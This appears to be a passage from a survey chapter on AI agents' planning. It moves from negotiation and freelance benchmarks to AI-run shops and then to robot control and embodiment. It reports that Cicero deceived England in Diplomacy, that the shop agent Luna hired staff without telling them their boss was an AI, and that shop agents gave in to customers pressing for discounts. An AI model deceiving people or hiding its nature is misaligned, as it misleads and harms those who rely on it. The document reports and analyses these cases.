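The researchers described Cicero as largely honest because, by default, it wrote messages that matched its intended moves. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *AI Deception*. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England in the North Sea. It then promised to protect England there, and once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany. Basing messages on the moves planned for one turn doesn't make a program keep promises about later turns. When the plan changes, nothing in this design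 penalizes breaking a promise unless doing so affects what the other players are likely to do. The commitments that Bratman and colleagues recommended to save thought would also have made Cicero more trustworthy.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) tested how much Cicero's messages contributed to its success. They ran about two dozen games with people, which took more than 200 hours of the players' time. Cicero usually beat the human players, but it was poor at persuading and deceiving them, and the researchers concluded that it won mainly through strategy. Its predictions of people's moves were evidently good enough to plan with, but its messages changed those moves less than one would expect from its win record.

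### Freelance work through software

An agent can also act through software without negotiating with anyone. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 240 freelance projects, including animations, floor plans, games and data analysis. A typical project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few had taken over 100 hours. The agent got the client's brief and the necessary files. People then judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

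In October 2025, the best of six agents succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that by November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 and 18% for the previous Fable model.

The failures of 2025 were partly failures of planning. Of the work submitted, 36% was incomplete, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and 15% was inconsistent, such as a house that looked different from one drawing to the next. Poor quality was more common, at 46%, and 18% of submissions had corrupted or empty files. Some submissions had more than one fault. Mazeika and colleagues add that the agents often couldn't check their own work, especially if that meant looking at a building or playing a game.

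The index hardly tests whether an agent can deal with people. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client or working in a team, and made sure that each brief contained everything the agent needed. Real clients often leave something out, and the agent should then ask them about it. An agent could therefore score 100% and still be bad at noticing what a client has left out.

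### Running a shop by message

A series of experiments by Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, comes closer to this. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first, in which the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers. When it needed physical work done, it emailed people at Andon Labs, who filled the shelves for an hourly fee. The shop lost money. A second report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), covers the following months, when newer models ran the shop with better tools.

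Andon Labs then signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to run it, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and hired two people, but didn't tell them at the start that their boss would be an AI (SFist, *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI*, 2026). Four months later the business was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, bought supplies for a conference while about 25 journalists tried to break it (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026).

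Some of the agents' mistakes were failures of planning and others were failures to read people. A rough test is whether the plan would still have gone wrong if everyone involved had been honest and had wanted it to succeed:

| What went wrong | Reported by | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss | Anthropic | Planning |
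| Told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist | Anthropic | Planning |
| Scheduled nobody to work on opening day | SFist | Planning |
| Lost track of several orders when dozens of requests came in at once, and recorded some items as bought when they weren't | Lichtenberg | Planning |
| Believed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for one name for its new AI manager | Anthropic | Reading people |
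| Gave discounts and free goods to customers who pressed for them | Anthropic | Unclear |
| Approved every request for time off, even when this forced the shop to close | Entrepreneur | Planning, and perhaps the same weakness as the discounts |

An employee pointed out that nearly all the customers were Anthropic staff, so a staff discount made little sense. The agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made the agent act like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, it may have understood quite well what the customers wanted and cared too much about giving it to them, rather than failing to see that they were taking advantage.

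The planning failures were easier to fix. In the second phase, the agent could always see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Few weeks then ended in a loss. In effect, these changes made the agent check an action's preconditions before acting.

Anthropic also added a second agent as manager to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which cost the shop even more per sale than discounts. Both agents used the same model and shared many of its blind spots, so the manager was a poor check on the shopkeeper.

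The agents remained easy to fool in the second phase. After the supposed vote on a name, the shopkeeper announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected as the real head of the business, and the people running the experiment had to step in. Vendo did better in 2026. One journalist forged a letter from the conference hotel, naming senior colleagues, to make a forbidden purchase look official, and Vendo rejected it. But that was a single attempt, and the same agent lost track of its orders. It had to buy everything the night before the conference, and the supplies arrived just in time.

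None of these experiments compared the agent with a person running the same business, and many of the office shop's customers were trying to trick it. Andon Labs also helped Luna with the lease and permits and guaranteed its employees' pay. The results are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes agents make than of how well the strongest current models could run a business, since Luna started with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is weaker than Claude Fable 5.2.

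Luna could sometimes repair a bad plan with another message. When it found that nobody was due to work on opening day, it contacted its employees and one of them came in. It was worse at keeping to its own decisions. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna answered 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries", and that it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written. The people Luna had hired for physical work also ended up doing some of its planning. One of them, Kaia Rivera, told *The New York Times* that she had to "boss the boss" because it forgot things.

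## Acting with a body, and whether one is needed

A robot has to choose every movement itself, whereas an agent that works through messages can leave movement to people, who pick up a box without thinking about their joints. Suppose a robot arm has seven joints with 10 settings each, and the robot sends it 50 commands a second. Each command has 10⁷ options, so there are 10³⁵⁰ possible one-second movements, compared with 10²⁰ sequences for the whole plan in the running example. Real joints can't jump from one setting to any other, but if each joint could only stay where it is or move one setting up or down, there would still be about 10¹⁶⁷ possible movements.

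The results of a movement are also hard to predict. At a reach of 80 cm, an error of one degree at the shoulder puts the hand 1.4 cm off. If the camera image is a quarter of a second old, a hand moving at half a metre per second is more than 12 cm from where it appears to be. These errors may not matter in open air, but on contact, a finger that is a few millimetres off can knock a cup over instead of slipping inside its rim.

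### Correcting errors instead of predicting them

A *feedback controller* repeatedly measures the error and pushes against it. One common type, the PD controller (short for "proportional-derivative"), sets the force on each joint to

a × (target − position) − b × speed

where a and b are fixed numbers. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second slows it down so that it doesn't swing past. If a controller removes a fifth of the remaining error 50 times a second, an error of 5 cm shrinks to about 0.6 mm in 0.4 seconds. The planner doesn't need to know whether friction, a heavy saucepan or a sudden knock caused the error.

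The measurements have to be recent, however. If the same controller uses measurements 12 steps old (about a quarter of a second), it keeps correcting errors it has already removed, and the arm swings further and further from the target. Robots therefore run these corrections close to the motors and use slower computation only to choose the targets. Choosing two targets a second instead of 50 commands leaves 10¹⁴ possible one-second movements.

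### Finding a path round obstacles

The arm also has to reach its target without hitting anything. John Reif showed in 1979 that deciding whether a jointed object can get from one position to another without a collision is PSPACE-hard, so in the worst case it is at least as hard as the STRIPS problems in Bylander's theorem. In practice, robots often find a path by trying positions at random. A well-known method is the *rapidly exploring random tree*, which Steven LaValle introduced in 1998. It starts with the arm's current pose and repeats these steps:

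1. Pick a random pose, meaning a random setting for all seven joints.
2. Find the closest pose that the tree already contains.
3. Move a short way from there towards the random pose. If the arm hits nothing, add the new pose to the tree.
4. Stop if the new pose is close enough to the target.

Random poses mostly fall in large regions that the tree hasn't reached, so the tree spreads out quickly. The planner only has to check the poses it tries, whereas a grid with 100 settings per joint would contain 10¹⁴ poses. The method will almost certainly find a path eventually if one exists with some room to spare, but it may take a very long time to find one through a narrow gap, and it can't show that no path exists.

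### Choosing steps and movements together

Suppose a robot has to put a sweet potato into an air fryer, and the potato is behind a bowl. A classical planner might produce the steps "pick up the potato" and "put it in the fryer", but whether the arm can carry them out depends on shapes and distances that the STRIPS description leaves out.

*Task and motion planning* combines the two kinds of search. The task planner proposes steps, and the motion planner looks for a path for each one. If the bowl blocks every path, the motion planner reports this as a new fact, and the task planner adds a step to move the bowl. The robot must also choose where to put the bowl so that it doesn't block the fryer. There are infinitely many possible places, so the program typically samples a few, along with a few grips, and the task planner chooses among them.

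Because the motion planner can't prove that a path doesn't exist, it has to give up after some time, and the robot may then move a bowl that wasn't in the way. Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez proposed in 2011 that the robot work out the details of only the next step, carry it out, and then plan the following one. This saves a lot of computation but can go wrong if an early step can't be undone. These methods also usually need the shape and position of every object, which a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen doesn't have.

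### A slow layer and a fast layer

Many recent robots instead use learned models, with a slow layer that chooses steps and a fast layer that controls movement. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu describe Google DeepMind's slow layer, which plans the steps of a task. It can use any *vision-language-action model*, a network that takes camera images and an instruction and returns movements, to carry them out. *RoboCasa365* (2026) describes a similar split in GR00T N1.5, another robot model.

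In April 2026, the company Physical Intelligence released a model with about five billion parameters. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, explain how its layers work together. When the robot loads a sweet potato into an air fryer, they do the following:

| Layer | What it produces | How often |
|---|---|---|
| A trained policy, or a person | The next step, such as "open the air fryer with the left hand" | When the robot is ready for a new step |
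| An image generator | Pictures of how the scene should look after the step | At each new step, and at least every 4 seconds |
| The action model | 50 joint targets, enough for one second | After the robot has used 15 or 25 of them |
| A PD controller | Forces on the joints | Continuously |

A task of this kind can take up to five minutes, or 15,000 commands at 50 per second, but the top layer needs to give only about five instructions. Each layer can correct errors that the one below it can't. If the arm is slightly off its target, the controller pulls it back. If the gripper is about to miss the handle, the action model can adjust within half a second. If the drawer is still shut, the top layer can repeat the instruction.

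The pictures add details that the words leave out. For the instruction "open the fridge door," for example, a picture of the gripper on the handle shows how to hold it. The two upper layers run separately, so the arm doesn't have to stop and wait for them. Ai and colleagues also trained the action model with simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds, so that the arm can keep moving smoothly while the model computes the next targets.

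None of these layers compares alternative plans. The image generator is a limited world model, because it shows what success would look like but not what different actions would lead to. The robot is therefore mainly an example of training replacing search.

### V-JEPA 2 and the goal image

A robot can also use a learned world model to search for its movements. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) built one based on Yann LeCun's proposal to predict abstract representations instead of pixels. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict representations of hidden parts of each video. This doesn't teach the network what a robot's actions do, so they trained a second network to predict the next representation from the current one and an action. For this they used under 62 hours of video of robot arms, with the position of the gripper in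 each frame.

The robot gets a picture of the goal. To choose an action, it samples 800 candidates, predicts the result of each, and measures how far each predicted representation is from the goal picture's representation. It then samples 800 more around the best ones, and does this for ten rounds in all. After carrying out the chosen action, it looks again and repeats the procedure.

An action consists of seven numbers for the movement, rotation and grip of the hand. With ten settings for each, there would be ten million actions, but the planner tries only 8,000. Assran and colleagues found that in a reaching task, the distance to the goal changed fairly smoothly with the action. When that happens, a slightly better action is usually closer to the best one, so a planner doesn't have to try them all.

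They tested the system in two laboratories that were not in its training data and compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model. Octo had learned from over a million recorded robot movements, and the researchers had trained it further on the collection from which the 62 hours came. These are the average success rates, with 10 attempts per task in each laboratory:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
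|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Choosing one action took 16 seconds on a single graphics processor, so the 18 actions of a pick-and-place task took nearly five minutes of planning. With Cosmos, a model that generates video, each action took four minutes even though the planner tried only a tenth as many candidates. At that rate, the same task would take over an hour, and Cosmos never succeeded at it. This is good evidence for LeCun's view that a planner can work without predicting pixels.

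In these timed tests the planner looked only one action ahead, and people supplied the subgoals. For the pick-and-place tasks, these were a picture of the object in the gripper and another of the object near its destination. Without them, the robot would have needed to plan further ahead, because reaching for a cup doesn't at first make the scene look more like one with the cup somewhere else. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that prediction errors and the number of possible action sequences both grow as the planner looks further ahead. They also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

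### Long and unfamiliar tasks

Some robots in 2026 can carry out tasks lasting several minutes. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that Google DeepMind's system can handle tasks with hundreds of decisions and try again when a step fails. In March, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes. Task length is therefore less of an obstacle than it was, at least when the robot has practised the parts. It is harder to tell how well robots do in unfamiliar situations, because companies usually test their own models and choose what to demonstrate. The Gemini Robotics 2 video shows robots tidying up and tying a rubbish bag, but Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* reports that the company had trained the model specifically on every task shown in the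 video.

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, and 60–80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a new robot. In one test, it folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms and succeeded 80% of the time, although all the training data on folding laundry came from other robots. Ten experienced human operators, also folding shirts with these arms for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time.

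New tasks with many steps still need human help. π0.7 fails when told only to cook a sweet potato, but a person can talk it through the steps. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports air fryer success rates of 5% without instructions and 95% with human guidance. Ai and colleagues then trained the top layer on the instructions from such sessions, and the robot did about as well alone as it had with a person talking. The action model could evidently make the movements already and lacked only the sequence of steps.

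The air fryer may also have been less new to the model than it sounds. The researchers found two training episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, and The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points to other training footage in which an arm opens one and puts a bottle inside. Ai and colleagues accept that nobody can be certain which tasks are new to a model with so much training data, but they argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar parts.

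New movements seem to be harder for robots than new goals. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports the earlier model's average progress through its tasks on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.83 in familiar conditions, 0.81 when things looked different, 0.76 with new instructions and 0.70 on new tasks, but only 0.54 when the task required new actions. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports a similar pattern in earlier benchmarks, where moving the camera, the robot or the objects usually affects robot models more than changing the lighting or the background. The arm has to move differently if a cup is somewhere else, but not if only the lighting changes.

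Physical contact remains difficult for robots even with practice. Dutchcowboys' *Gemini Robotics 2* reports that the model succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew something from a lamp holder but only 36% of attempts to screw it in, probably because the threads have to line up first.

Google DeepMind's next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, came out in November 2026. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) describes a test on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz factories, where humanoid robots took loose parts from bins and arranged them on trays in the order each car needed. They succeeded 96% of the time. If that is the rate per tray, a robot would fill ten trays in a row without a failure only about two-thirds of the time. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports a warning from Kanishka Rao of Google DeepMind that the remaining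 4% will be difficult. Carolina Parada, who heads the company's robotics work, added that developers must choose between high accuracy on particular tasks and a wide range of tasks.

### Whether planning in general needs a body

Researchers disagree about whether an agent needs a body to plan well even when someone else will carry out the plan.

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it is fairly easy to make computers do as well as adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to improve movement and the senses but comparatively little time to improve abstract reasoning. People find reasoning hard because they are not very good at it, and movement easy because most of the work is unconscious. The observation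 has held up well. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more planning problems than the best competition planner, but a robot from the same company can't reliably screw something into a lamp holder.

Brooks thought bodies should be built first because movement is difficult, and he expected reasoning to be fairly simple for a creature that could already get around. But machines learned to reason in text well before they could move competently, which suggests that much planning doesn't depend on skilled movement.

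A stronger argument for bodies is that knowledge of consequences comes from acting. In a 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a small carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. When the researchers later lowered the kittens towards a surface, the walkers put out their paws but the passengers did not. The passengers recovered soon after they could move freely. Watching had apparently not taught them how their own movements changed what they saw. An agent that only watches has a similar problem. If it sees people carrying umbrellas on wet days, it can't tell from this alone whether umbrellas cause rain, but it could find out by opening one and seeing whether it rains.

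Language also leaves out much of what people learn by using their bodies. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that people know more than they can tell, and someone who rides a bicycle well usually can't explain how they balance. A planner that has only read about kitchens may not know how hard to pull a stuck drawer, or that wet plates are slippery enough that a person should carry fewer at once. π0.7's designers met the same problem, so they added pictures to the written instructions.

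The opposing view is that an agent can get this knowledge from recorded data, simulation and other people. V-JEPA 2 is the best example of this. It needed less than one hour of recorded actions for every 16,000 hours of ordinary video, and those recordings came from robots in other laboratories. π0.7's image generator learned partly from videos of people and material from the web. Its pictures were crucial when the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, the reverse of what it had always done in training. For Gemini Robotics 2.5, another model generated thousands of simulated trials from camera recordings of real scenes. An agent that only writes text can also ask people to do the physical work and report what happened.

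Research on people provides some evidence for this view too. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza (2016) studied people born without arms or with severely shortened ones. In eight experiments, these people could generally recognise, predict and remember arm movements as well as other people. They therefore didn't need to have made a movement to understand it, although they had spent their lives acting with the bodies they had.

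Current systems support a position between the two. Nearly all robot models still need data from bodies, and often from the body they will control. In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), Physical Intelligence offers companies its latest models as a service, and a new application begins with uploading data and training the model further on it. But one robot can use another's experience. Gemini Robotics 2's smallest model can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. So an agent may need information that only acting can provide, but not have to do the acting itself. This is compatible with the theorem that general agents contain world models, because the theorem doesn't specify how they acquire those models.

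It is less clear whether an agent learns more from its own attempts. When Ai and colleagues removed recordings of earlier models' attempts from π0.7's training data, the model got worse at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes, mostly because it was slower. However, the recordings came from other models rather than π0.7 itself, and those tasks test skilled movement more than the choice of steps.

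A fairer test would separate planning from movement. Researchers could train two models of the same size on the same text and video, give only one of them recordings of robots' actions, and have people carry out both models' plans exactly as written. If the model with the recordings was better at planning how to fix a leaking tap but not at planning a conference, data from bodies would matter for planning physical work but not for planning in general. Researchers could also repeat the carousel experiment with robots, letting one model choose what to try while another learned only from recordings of the first model's actions. If the model that chose its actions made better plans, even for tasks that involve no movement, that would be strong evidence that a general planner needs to act.
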